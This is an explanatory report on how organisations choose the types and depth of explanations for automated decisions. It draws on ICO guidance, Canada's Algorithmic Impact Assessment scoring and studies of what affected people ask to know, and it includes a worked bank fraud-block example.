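People may also want a fuller explanation once the urgency has passed. The driver may not care on Friday night why her bank stopped the card, but she may want to know by Monday. A team can send the urgent information first and the rest later, and it can publish its safety testing well in advance.

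### Audience

The choice of explanation depends partly on who will receive it, what they already know, and whether they will need help to use it. The ICO suggests a rationale explanation for people who know the subject of the decision, such as employees whose work a system assesses, because they can follow the reasoning. People with technical knowledge may also want the safety and performance explanation. For people with neither kind of knowledge, the ICO thinks a responsibility explanation and some reassurance about safety may be more helpful.

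People with little expertise may struggle to follow a complicated explanation, but they can need the reasons for a decision more than experts do. A banker refused a car loan can probably guess why, while an applicant who has never seen a credit report can't. The ICO accepts that plain reasons can still help people with little knowledge. A team should usually match the wording and level of detail to people's expertise, and be slow to drop the rationale because they lack it.

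Sometimes a person would rather have an expert assess the reasons for a decision. The ICO gives the example of a doctor, who can examine a complex result and judge independently whether the reasons are sound. This works if the doctor can see the reasons as well as the result, is free to disagree with it, and acts for the patient. A bank's fraud analyst may meet the first two conditions but works for the bank, so a customer has less reason to rely on the analyst's judgement.

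A hospital that leaves the reasoning to an AI system has to write two explanations, one for clinicians and one for patients. According to *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), clinicians typically need to inspect what contributed to a prediction, while patients need an accessible account that doesn't alarm them. An explanation written for the wrong reader can lead people to rely on the system inappropriately, even if the evidence in the explanation is correct. Hospitals should be careful about trying not to alarm patients, because some are at high risk and need to know it.

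The ICO recommends designing explanations for the most vulnerable recipients, using plain language and, where possible, visual aids. Organisations may also have to make reasonable adjustments under the Equality Act 2010, such as providing large print.

Children need particular care, because a decision that hardly matters to an adult can be significant for a child. The ICO describes an online game that profiles children as they play and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. An impact explanation would be more useful here than most others, perhaps saying "We are offering you this because we think it will make you play for longer." A team that thought only about the sector might miss this and treat the game as harmless entertainment. There is little research to draw on, so a company should test its wording with children of the right age. *ExTra CTI*, by the organisers of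 a workshop on children and technology, reports a noticeable gap in work on how robots should explain themselves to children.

### Starting from people's questions

The four factors help a team notice types it might have forgotten, but they are too general to show exactly what people want to know. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, warn that guidelines "may not be granular enough" for particular users and systems, and recommend starting with the questions people ask. This builds on Liao's earlier *Questioning the AI* (2020), which argues that whether an explanation is suitable depends on the question being asked.

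Their method has four steps:

1. Ask users what they want to know about the system, why they want to know it and what a good answer would look like.
2. Group the questions and decide which groups matter most, by counting them or by discussion in the team.
3. Work with engineers to find a technique that can answer each important group.
4. Design the explanation, test it against what users said they needed, and improve it.

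Liao and colleagues tried this with a team developing a system to predict patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospital admission. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions, between 3 and 12 each. One participant wanted to know what had worked for earlier patients with the same risk profile. A designer who considered only domain, data, urgency and audience would be unlikely to think of that question, but the answer could change a patient's care.

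The method also separates questions that the ICO groups under "rationale". "Why did I get this result?", "Why didn't I get the other one?" and "What would have to change?" need different answers and often different techniques. A team that has chosen "rationale" still has to decide which of these questions to answer.

However, people can only ask about things they know exist. Liao and colleagues noticed that participants with more experience of AI asked more questions and more varied ones. A loan applicant who has never heard of credit agencies won't ask which one supplied her data. The nine participants were also all doctors or nurses, and patients might have asked different questions.

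The question categories also have a gap, since none of the nine in Liao and colleagues' guide is about who is responsible. Six are about how or why the system produces its results, and the others cover performance, data and output. Bias comes up mainly as a possible flaw in the training data. A team using this method can find the questions it missed by comparing its own with the ICO's list of six explanation types.

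Researchers can collect people's questions before a system exists. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) refers to earlier work in which its authors gave scenarios to 16 people with a stake in nuclear robotics and asked what information they would want. A council or a bank could do the same with a one-page description of a decision.

### Starting from people's roles

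Another approach is for the team to list everyone who needs an explanation and work out their goals. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) divides these people into developers, who want to improve the model; operators such as doctors and bankers, who use its results; validators such as auditors, who check it; and subjects such as patients and customers, who are affected by its results. One person can have several of these roles. The team then chooses what to explain to each group and how.

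This method is good at preventing the common mistake of writing one explanation for staff and giving it to everyone. Chari (2024), in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, gives an example in which a customer and a loan officer need different explanations. The ICO's audience factor mentions staff and auditors but focuses on the decision recipient and gives little help with the others.

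Thinking about roles can also reveal people who didn't receive the decision. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) summarises IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on transparency whose five groups include bystanders and accident investigators. If a bank blocks a joint account because of one partner's payment, the other partner, who now can't buy food, is a kind of bystander.

But the groups are too broad to determine what an explanation should contain. Dhar and colleagues say that subjects want to understand a decision, contest it or build trust in it. As with the ICO's types, contesting a decision and building trust in it can call for different explanations. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the interests of different groups can also conflict. A list of roles helps a team see these conflicts, but the team still has to decide whose needs come first.

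### A procedure for choosing and recording

The methods work well together. A team can use questions to find out what people need, roles to check whether it has forgotten anyone, and the four factors to check whether it has missed any types of explanation.

1. **Describe the decision in a sentence.** Say what the system decides, about whom, from what data and how quickly. "Healthcare" is not enough.
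2. **List the questions that recipients can act on.** Next to each one, write the action and the deadline. Ask some recipients if possible, and otherwise use complaints, call records or scenarios. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, the researchers similarly looked at whether an explanation would help the person act on the decision.
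3. **Mark the types that the law requires.** The team can decide how to present these, but can't drop them.
4. **Go through the factors and mark the types that each makes important.** Write the reason beside every mark.
5. **Resolve conflicts.** Put the information that people need soonest first. If part of an explanation could cause harm, remove that part and keep the rest. Move types that are useful but not urgent to a later layer or message.
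6. **Record the result.** Include the reasons, the types that the team moved down, who made the choice and what would make them reconsider.

Ranking the explanation types by their total marks from step 4 counts some reasons twice. An emergency in a hospital is both urgent and safety-critical, so safety and performance explanations get two marks for much the same reason. A single strong reason, such as a known history of discrimination, can also matter more than three weak ones.

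The written reasons, which the ICO also asks for in Task 1, should be specific enough for somebody else to disagree with. An auditor can check "We ranked fairness low because refusal rates were similar for men and women last year", but not "Fairness is not relevant". The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, a course based on the same six types, advises teams to revisit the contextual factors when they present the explanation. By then the organisation may be using the system for something new, as the hospital did when it started double-booking.

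### An urgent fraud block

Suppose a bank customer whose rent is due on Monday tries to send £1,900 to a new payee from a new phone at 6pm on a Friday. He has never made a payment like this before. A fraud detection system blocks his account before anyone at the bank looks at the case.

The ICO says that automatically freezing an account because of possible fraud can be a significant decision. If it is significant in this case, the rationale explanation, the impact explanation and part of the responsibility explanation are compulsory.

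The four factors give a reason to use each of the six explanation types, but don't rank the types. False alarms are a familiar problem in fraud detection, so safety and performance matter in this domain. The system uses behavioural data, which is a reason to explain the data and fairness, and also the rationale, since the customer could change his behaviour. Urgency is a reason to explain impact as well as safety and performance. The audience is anyone with a bank account, including people who will need help from a person, so responsibility matters too.

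The customer's own questions should decide what goes in the bank's message. Before Monday he can use the answers about what has stopped working, which payment caused the problem and whom he can call. He can't do much over the weekend with the results of the bank's accuracy tests, so the bank should depart from the ICO's advice on urgency and put most of the safety and performance explanation on its website. If most of the payments the bank stops are genuine, it might still be worth saying so in the message, to make it clear that the bank isn't accusing him of anything.

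The harder conflict is that an explanation that helps the customer can also help criminals. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that explaining the factors behind decisions lets people challenge mistakes and exposes bias. Normally, if people could change their behaviour, that is a good reason to tell them what would have led to a different result. Here, a thief would learn how large a payment he could make without setting off the system.

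The bank can name the payment and the new phone but leave out the thresholds. If a thief made the payment, he already knows about it. The bank should send the message to contact details it held before the new phone appeared, in case that phone is the thief's. It should also say that it has left something out and why, as the Dutch regulator's draft recommends for systems that people might try to game. Money-laundering law can restrict what a bank tells a customer about its suspicions, so the bank's lawyers need to check the wording.

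The record might look like this:

| Type | Why it matters here | What the bank does | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Law, urgency | Opens the message with what has stopped working and what will happen to the rent | He may need to pay the rent another way |
| Responsibility | Law, audience | Gives a 24-hour number for the fraud team next | It is his only way to lift the block in time |
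| Rationale | Law, changeable behaviour | Names the payment and the new phone, without thresholds | He can confirm or report the payment |
| Data | Behavioural data | Says in one line that it used payment and device records, with more on request | He already recognises the data |
| Safety and performance | Domain, urgency | Includes one sentence about false alarms and publishes its test results | The full results won't help him this weekend |
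| Fairness | Behavioural data | Publishes how often it wrongly blocks different groups | He can't act on it now, but he or a regulator may later |

A customer who calls the bank on a Friday night needs to reach someone with the authority to lift the block. The law generally gives the bank a month to act on a challenge, by which time the customer's rent would be several weeks late. The ICO says that how people put their side of the case should depend partly on how far they can reverse or reduce the effects within a certain time.

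Different data could change this ranking. The solicitor Jeremy Asher told The Independent that sudden, unexplained account closures were ruining people's lives. According to the newspaper, banks check privately run databases of suspected fraud when they review existing accounts. Asher said that adding a marker requires only reasonable suspicion, far less than it takes to prove a crime. If such a marker had caused the block, confirming Friday's payment would not restore the customer's access to his money. The data explanation would then have to move near the top of the message, because he would need to know which database the bank had checked and who had added his name to it.

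## Setting the depth of the explanation by its effect on the person

Once a team has chosen its explanation types, it should decide how much of each to give based mostly on how the AI decision affects the person.

Take the reasons for refusing credit. A bank can give them at several depths:

1. "We refused you because of your existing debts."
2. "Your existing repayments take up 54% of your income, and our limit is 45%."
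3. "We counted these four debts, which a credit agency reported to us on 3 November", followed by each lender, balance and monthly payment.

The first explanation is probably enough for a customer who asked for an extra £50 on her overdraft. The third lets an applicant for an £8,000 loan discover that one of the debts belongs to somebody else, and the size of the loan gives her good reason to check. A deeper explanation is more specific to the person and gives her more that she can verify. It is often longer too, but length alone doesn't make it deeper.

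A decision's impact is less useful for choosing types of explanation, because equally serious decisions can raise different questions. A prisoner refused parole and a patient advised to have heart surgery both have a lot at stake, but the prisoner may want to know whether the system is fair to people from his neighbourhood, while the patient may want to know how often it is wrong. A team can tell from the seriousness of these decisions that one reassuring sentence won't be enough, but not which type of explanation to put first.

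### The parts of impact

People can argue for a long time about whether a decision is "high impact". They will find it easier to agree on its parts.

| Part | What the team should find out | What to explain more fully if the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | What is the worst that could realistically happen to the person? | The reasons, and the evidence behind them |
| Reversibility | Could the person get back to where they were, and how much effort would it take? | How to challenge the decision before it takes effect |
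| Duration | How long will the effects last, and will other organisations see the decision? | When the person can reapply and when the record expires |
| Number of people | How many people does the system decide about, and what share of them might it get wrong? | Published test results and comparisons between groups |
| Vulnerability | Who would the decision hurt most? | Practical consequences and where to get help |
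| Alternatives | Can the person get the same thing elsewhere, or ask for a human decision from the start? | How to use the alternative |

To judge how severe an effect is, a team can use the list in the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions. It covers effects on a person's finances, work, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. The ICO wrote the list to help organisations decide whether a decision is legally significant, but a team can also use it to check for harms it might miss. A bank, for example, might not think of the effect on a person's reputation.

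A decision counted as reversible can still have effects that can't be undone. Canada's immigration department uses a system to approve routine requests to extend study permits, and leaves every refusal to an officer. The department counts the effects as reversible because a refused student has 90 days to reapply or can go to court, according to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). But a student who misses a term while reapplying or going to court can't get that term back.

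The number of people affected matters mainly for what the organisation publishes. If a system refuses 10,000 people a flat, even a small error rate harms many of them, and researchers and journalists can notice the errors only if the organisation releases figures. Each person's refusal letter doesn't need to be more detailed than if they were the only one refused.

Canada's government asks its departments about most of these parts. The questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) cover how long effects last, which groups will suffer most and what happens to people the system wrongly includes or overlooks. They don't cover whether a person could go elsewhere, presumably because someone dealing with a government usually can't. A private company should ask about this, because a refusal by one of 30 lenders matters less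 than a refusal by the only water company in the area.

### Case-by-case judgement in the 2020 guidance

The ICO describes the impact of AI decisions as a range. Decisions about life and death, or about a person's liberty or legal status, are the most severe. Refusing someone a utility or targeting them with a political message is less severe but still significant. Directing a passenger to a particular ticket counter to manage airport queues is trivial.

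The ICO says that fairness, safety and performance, and impact explanations are often important when a decision has a high impact, because people want to know that it is safe and fair and how it will affect them. It adds that rationale and responsibility explanations can matter just as much, for instance if the person could change the data or dispute what the system inferred from it. Because this covers five of the six types, it helps little in choosing between them, but it makes sense as advice to explain more when the impact is high.

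The ICO says there is "no hard and fast rule" and tells organisations to judge each case with people who have technical, policy, compliance and domain expertise. It leaves decision recipients out of that discussion, though they are the most likely to know how a week without money affects a household.

The ICO's contrast between a luxury retailer's complaints system and a critical-care system is more useful for deciding how deep an explanation should go than for distinguishing between sectors. If the retailer's system makes a mistake, a customer waits longer for an answer, but she can write again and suffers no lasting harm. A critical-care patient may die because of a mistake and can't look for a bed elsewhere. The retailer can therefore explain its triage in a sentence or two on its complaints page, while the hospital needs to give clinicians enough detail to overrule a ranking and families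 a proper account of how staff used it.

This contrast is easy because every part of impact leads to the same conclusion except the number of people affected, which could be larger at the retailer. Harder cases fall in between. Suppose a customer complains to the retailer that her new perfume has burned her skin. The same system now has to make a decision about someone's health, and an explanation written for complaints about scratched watches won't tell her how to reach a person quickly.

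### Fixed grades in Canada

Canada's federal government uses a points system instead. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to grade each system before using it, and the grade determines what they must explain. The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department can't avoid the duty to explain by having a person approve the decision.

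Departments work out the grade with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. The last column below comes from the 2023 text of the directive.

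| Level | Score | Typical effects | Explanation the department owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, little to no impact | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | A published, general explanation of common results |
| 2, moderate | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | An individual explanation with any refusal of a benefit or service, or any regulatory action, as well as a published general description |
| 3, high | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | The same as Level 2 |
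| 4, very high | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | The same as Level 2 |

The directive therefore requires only two depths of explanation across its four levels. Above Level 2, it mostly adds other protections. At Levels 3 and 4, a human must make the final decision, and at Level 4 the department also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 changes the depth of the explanation more than its subject. Both levels cover the reasons, the data and how to challenge the result, but from Level 2 upward the person gets the reasons for their own case. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept this division and specified that the individual explanation would include the main factors, with details such as their weights or scores, and how officers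 used the system's output. The draft also proposed publishing the results of reviews and audits at every level, which would give people part of a safety and performance explanation.

The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, so anyone adopting the duties should check the current wording. The amendment seems to have kept the division at Level 2. Later that year, the immigration department assessed its study permit system at Level 2, and refused applicants will receive a detailed explanation, according to Immigration News Canada. The system had 58 risk points, or 34% on the current scale. The department scored 69 on reducing risks, which qualified it for the 15% deduction and lowered the result to 29%.

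### One assessment from score to explanation

The employment department's system for sorting unemployment benefit claims was harder to judge. When new information about a claim arrives, the department may have to recalculate the benefit. It faces about 300,000 of these recalculations each year, and it faced more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. For old claims, the department trained a model to predict whether recalculating would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close cases where the model predicted no change, so that officers could concentrate on the rest.

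Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the system 30 points. Data accounts for 18 of them, including four for using personal information, four for using several sources and four for connecting to other computer systems. The impact questions add only nine because the department chose the mildest answer on reversibility, duration and every kind of harm. The other three come from the project and the type of decision.

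The maximum score at the time appears to have been 126, the figure in an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. On that scale, 30 points would be about 24% of the maximum, just inside Level 1. The department scored 29 out of 46 for reducing risks, which was too low to qualify for the deduction.

At Level 1, the department had to publish a plain-language explanation of:

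- the system's role in the decision;
- the data it uses, where the data come from and how the department collects them;
- the criteria it applies;
- what its output means;
- the main factors behind a decision;
- how people can challenge the result, where appropriate.

The department did not have to tell individual claimants that a model had led it to close their cases. The directive makes the assessment one of the places where people should find the general explanation, but this assessment gives little detail. It clearly describes the system's role and the three possible predictions. On the criteria, it says only that the department applied a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to data from its benefit systems, and it doesn't name the main factors.

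A claimant loses money if the model wrongly predicts no change and the department closes a case that would have raised the benefit. An earlier set of Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for what appears to be the same triage, estimates a median loss of C$300 and an average of C$900, so some people lose far more than C$300. The department does random checks and recalculates a claim if the claimant asks, but people who don't know about the closed case have little reason to ask.

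That earlier assessment put the system at Level 2, with 27 points. The score later went up while the level went down, so the scale must have changed between the two versions. The department also reversed its answer that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which had added three points. Those points would have brought the later score to 33, or 26%, and kept the system at Level 2.

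The department would then have had to give an individual explanation whenever it refused a benefit. It might have struggled to do so, because it said in both versions of the questionnaire that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions. It could also have argued that closing a recalculation nobody had requested isn't a refusal.

### How the two methods compare

Fixed grades should be more consistent, because two teams that give the same answers get the same level. The benefit claims show how much this consistency depends on the version of the tool and on judgements within the answers. The grades are also coarse. *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, lists a system for visitor records and another for privately sponsored refugees at the same level, Level 2.

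A grade doesn't define what counts as a good explanation either. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet and that nobody had developed one, according to openparliament.ca.

Still, Canada's departments have to publish their answers, which is a big advantage over a private discussion between colleagues. Outsiders can see the inconsistencies in the benefit assessments only because the answers are public. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that immigration lawyers learned from an analysis published with another assessment that travel history and country of origin affected how a system sorted applicants. An organisation that follows the ICO's method could publish its reasoning too, but Task 1 only calls for a record.

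Both methods are easy to game. A team that wants to write less can call the impact low under the ICO's method. Canada's method has departments assess themselves and choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that never investigates a risk can get a lower score than one that investigates and finds it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an earlier online version, invited teams to use it as many times as they needed. Repeated use helps honest teams improve a design, but it also lets others find out which answer to change to lower their score.

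Departments have a reason to prefer Level 1, since projects at Level 2 and above must undergo peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The two benefit assessments don't show that the employment department was aiming for a lower level, but careless answers can lower the level just as dishonest ones can. In the later assessment, the department says both that the system connects to other computer systems and that it uses the information in a closed system with no such connections. It also explains the low impact on people's rights with a paragraph about officers' workload. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the tool, told Kaye that the quality of assessments had improved but still varied, and departments don't have to work with his team.

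The deduction for reducing risks causes a different problem. A system with 49 points would be at Level 2, but the deduction would bring it down to Level 1. Consultations and privacy assessments are worth having, but they don't reduce what a person loses when the system wrongly refuses them, so they are a poor reason to stop giving people their own explanation.

For small organisations, using judgement takes less work than using fixed grades. Canadian departments answer 106 questions at the design stage and again before launch, preferably with a team from several disciplines, and then review the answers regularly. A letting agent with one tenant-screening tool could work through the six parts of impact in an afternoon. For an organisation with dozens of systems, fixed grades may well take less work, because staff don't have to reason from scratch each time.

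### Decisions that are minor for most people and grave for a few

Adding up points can hide a serious effect on a small group. On Canada's current scale, a system with every point for impact and none elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level 2 ("moderate"). Adding every point for the project and the type of decision would raise the score only to 49%, still Level 2. A real system that dangerous would probably also gain points for its data and algorithm. For explanations, the greater risk is at the bottom of the scale, where a system that hardly affects most people can stay at Level 1 even if it badly hurts a few.

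The newer questions about the worst-affected groups should make departments notice those people. But each system still gets one level, so departments owe the same published page to someone who loses thousands of dollars as to someone who loses nothing.

The ICO's draft advice is that an organisation should apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can tell who will be seriously affected. This advice is about decisions that a system makes alone, but the principle is sensible for assisted decisions too.

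It is often hard to separate people accurately by how much a decision affects them. To know which claimants badly need C$300, the employment department would need details of their current rent, debts and savings, and it would be odd to collect all that just to decide who gets a letter. Organisations can also guess wrong. A passenger sent to a slower airport counter usually loses ten minutes, but one who can't stand for long may be in pain, and the queueing system probably has no record of who that is.

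Applying safeguards to everyone creates extra work. If the department wrote to every claimant whose case it closed, many would ask for a recalculation that changed nothing, and the backlog could return. The department could start with the cases where the model's predictions were least certain, or put a short notice in each claimant's online account: "We closed a review of your 2021 claim because our system predicted no change. If you think we owe you money, ask us to check it." This notice costs little per person and lets the few who need more ask for it.

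An organisation can combine a fixed minimum with judgement:

1. **Judge the six parts for the person the decision would hurt most.** The average recipient is the wrong test.
2. **Let the worst answer set the minimum depth.** Don't let good answers on other parts cancel it out.
3. **Treat an unknown answer as a bad one** until someone has investigated.
4. **Go deeper where the case calls for it.** Going below the minimum should need written reasons and approval from someone outside the team.

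When a decision could seriously harm a few people, these rules give everyone affected a specific reason and a quick way to reach a person. People can ask for the supporting detail, so the many who lose little don't have to read it. At the airport, a sign is enough: "Our system chose your counter. If you can't stand for long, tell any member of staff and we will serve you now."

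## What people affected by AI decisions ask to know

Teams mostly use their own judgement to rank explanation types and decide how detailed each should be. They can check their choices against studies in which researchers asked people what they would want to know. These studies are fairly good evidence of which questions to expect, but much weaker evidence of which to answer first.

### The citizens' juries of 2019

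The contextual factors in the 2020 guidance come largely from two citizens' juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. In a citizens' jury, members of the public spend several days hearing evidence on a policy question, discuss it and vote. The ICO and a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned the two juries, each of which had 18 jurors and lasted five days. The organisers picked the jurors from 451 applicants to resemble England's population and the range of public opinion about automation (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*).

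The jurors had to say whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. They considered four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each, they chose between three imaginary systems. The partial explanation in the table covers which variables mattered but not how.

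| Scenario | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation | Jurors who called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the medical cases, jurors wanted a fast and correct result, and some thought an explanation would be of little use because patients couldn't change the factors behind the decision. In the other two cases, they thought people could use the reasons to challenge a decision, do better next time or check for bias. No juror thought organisations should explain AI decisions in every context, according to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*.

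Thirteen jurors called an explanation of a kidney decision important, and 33 voted for the system without one. At least ten therefore wanted an explanation but would give it up for better matching, so the vote doesn't show that patients don't want explanations.

In the jurors' votes, "explanation" also meant only the rationale. Jurors could choose accuracy over an explanation because the organisers had told them how accurate each system was. A patient who has never seen the hospital's test results can't make that choice. The medical votes therefore strongly support giving patients a safety and performance explanation, but give little support for telling them less overall.

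The jurors' comments also support other types of explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues found that jurors asked who would answer for a wrong decision only in the medical scenarios, which is a reason to keep the responsibility explanation prominent there. Jurors raised bias in every scenario except stroke, so a hospital shouldn't rank the fairness explanation low just because its system is medical. One juror worried that the kidney data would favour people who were already fairly well.

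### Weaknesses in the jury evidence

The organisers knew that they were forcing jurors into an artificial choice between accuracy and explanations, since a simple model that people can follow is sometimes as accurate as an opaque one. They did this to find out how much jurors valued explanations, but the ICO concedes that it may have led jurors to put too much weight on accuracy.

The comparison between medical and other uses wasn't entirely fair either. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the others, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from any rejected job applicant or arrested person.

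A more serious problem is that jurors mostly imagined the system making correct decisions. One compared a kidney match to a lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know "which order the balls come up". That's reasonable for the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient passed over for the third time might want to know a good deal about how the system chose. Some of the industry experts who later discussed the results asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis.

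The two juries also disagreed about recruitment, despite hearing the same witnesses. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors voted for the system with a partial explanation, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems. Jurors discuss the question before they vote, so their votes are not independent, and the results are closer to two observations than to 36.

### From four scenarios to the contextual factors

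After the juries, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute held three roundtables in March 2019: one for data scientists and researchers, one for senior executives, and one for data protection officers, lawyers and consultants. Of the 57 attendees, 43 came from the private sector, nine from the public sector and five from the third sector. Very few came from small businesses.

Roundtable participants drew attention to who receives the explanation, suggesting, for example, that a doctor might need one more than the patient does. They also proposed letting people choose how much detail to see, as a layered explanation does. Some executives said that organisations blamed technical difficulty for poor explanations when the real obstacle was cost.

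From the juries and roundtables together, the interim report suggested seven factors that might affect what people want explained:

- how urgent the decision is;
- how much impact it has;
- whether the person can change the factors behind it;
- how much scope there is for bias;
- how much scope there is for interpretation;
- what type of data the system uses;
- who receives the explanation.

The final guidance has five, with domain added and some of the others merged or dropped.

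Four scenarios can't show which of seven factors matter. The stroke decision, for example, was urgent and safety-critical, used biological data, and depended on things the patient couldn't change. To separate the effects of these factors, researchers would need cases that combine them differently, such as an urgent decision based on spending records. The jurors' written reasons help a little, but the factors are best treated as sensible guesses.

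The six explanation types have even less evidence behind them. The organisers did not ask jurors about the content, format or timing of explanations. The ICO proposed the types afterwards, reasoning that people who don't want to work through the logic of a decision might still want something else, such as evidence that the system is safe. This reasoning seems right, but the juries never tested a ranking of the six types.

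### Workshops in four countries

Researchers at Google and the market research firm Ipsos ran a shorter version of the exercise in late 2019. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes five three-hour workshops with 12 people each, two in Germany and one each in Finland, the UK and the US. Participants discussed stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scoring and law enforcement, and again chose between more accurate and more transparent systems. The researchers changed the voting procedure during the study, so they published no vote counts.

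Like the jurors, participants often put accuracy first for strokes. But they thought much more about the chance that the system would be wrong about them. Several were angry or frightened at the idea of being in the 5% whom a 95% accurate system gets wrong. One American preferred a less accurate system because people would trust it less, which would make its mistakes easier to challenge.

The seriousness of a decision did not reliably predict whether participants wanted an explanation. Their answers also depended on whether the person affected would get another chance, whether that person could use the information, and whether the decision was mechanical or a matter of judgement. Someone whom a system has rated a poor fit for a team doesn't know why, unlike a driver fined after a camera caught them running a red light. The interim report's "scope for interpretation" covers this difference,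 and the final guidance would have been better if it had kept it as a separate factor.

Some participants cared more about having someone to argue with than about reasons. They wanted to say that the decision was correct under the rules but that a child's accident had left them with huge medical bills. Woodruff and colleagues call this "negotiability". It conflicts with treating everyone alike, a tension that Yurrita, Draws and Balayn also found in their research on fairness. An organisation can at least say in its responsibility explanation whether the reviewer is allowed to consider personal circumstances, so that applicants don't write a painful letter about things the reviewer must ignore.

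### What people ask when nobody gives them a menu

The juries and workshops offered people a fixed choice, whereas Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let people ask their own questions. They conducted interviews in German with 24 people who knew little about AI and asked them to vote on whether to adopt a system. Twelve considered an Austrian algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of finding work, and the other 12 considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people at home. The participants included job-seekers and retired people, as well as job counsellors, care workers and a doctor.

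Each person had 15 minutes to ask anything, then another 15 with a list of questions that Liao's earlier research had collected from AI practitioners. The researchers sorted the questions into four groups:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| How the system works, including its limits and errors | 187 |
| How people would use it in practice | 89 |
| Why and how the organisation is introducing it, and what might follow | 69 |
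| The data | 43 |

Technical detail probably should not rank first among explanations, even though it has the highest total. Participants asked many of the technical questions, and most of those about data, only after they had seen the list. Questions from the first 15 minutes are a better guide to what people want, while those from the second 15 show what people might find useful once they know it exists.

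The questions also depended heavily on the system. Twenty-eight of the 31 questions about which personal features a system considered were about the job algorithm. Thirty of the 31 questions about day-to-day operation were about the wristband, such as whether the wearer could shower with it. People who saw high risks tended to ask why the organisation wanted the system at all, while people who saw low risks asked how to operate it.

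The question "Why are you using this?" does not clearly fit any of the six explanation types. *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude et al., 2025) distinguishes explanations of how a system works from explanations of the norms and reasons behind its use. A job agency could give the second kind in one sentence: "We have fewer training places than applicants, and we use this score to help decide who gets one." People who distrust the agency may not believe this explanation, but they can still hold the agency to its stated purpose.

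Only four questions were about who was responsible for introducing the system. This is weak evidence for ranking responsibility low, because nobody had yet received a decision to complain about. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the information that justifies using a model on a whole population may be very different from what one person needs in order to understand and use a decision about them. Votes on adoption, including the juries', are therefore better evidence about process-based explanations than about outcome-based ones.

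### What people want after a bad decision

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied reactions to individual decisions, all of them unfavourable. They described imaginary people whom a system had, for example, refused a loan or a promotion, charged more for car insurance or locked out of a bank account. They compared four styles of rationale explanation:

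- how much each factor counted for or against the person;
- what would have had to be different (a counterfactual explanation);
- the most similar past case;
- statistics about people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

In the first online experiment, 325 people each rated 12 cases and saw either one style of explanation or none. The style made little difference to whether they thought the decisions were fair. In the second, 65 people read about applicants whom four different lenders or insurers had turned down, each giving its reasons in a different style. This time the style did affect how fair the decisions seemed, and citing a similar past case did worst, especially compared with giving a counterfactual.

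A common kind of customer research may overstate how much people care about the style of an explanation. If a bank shows people four draft letters side by side, they will probably pick a favourite, but a customer who receives only one letter may hardly care which style it uses.

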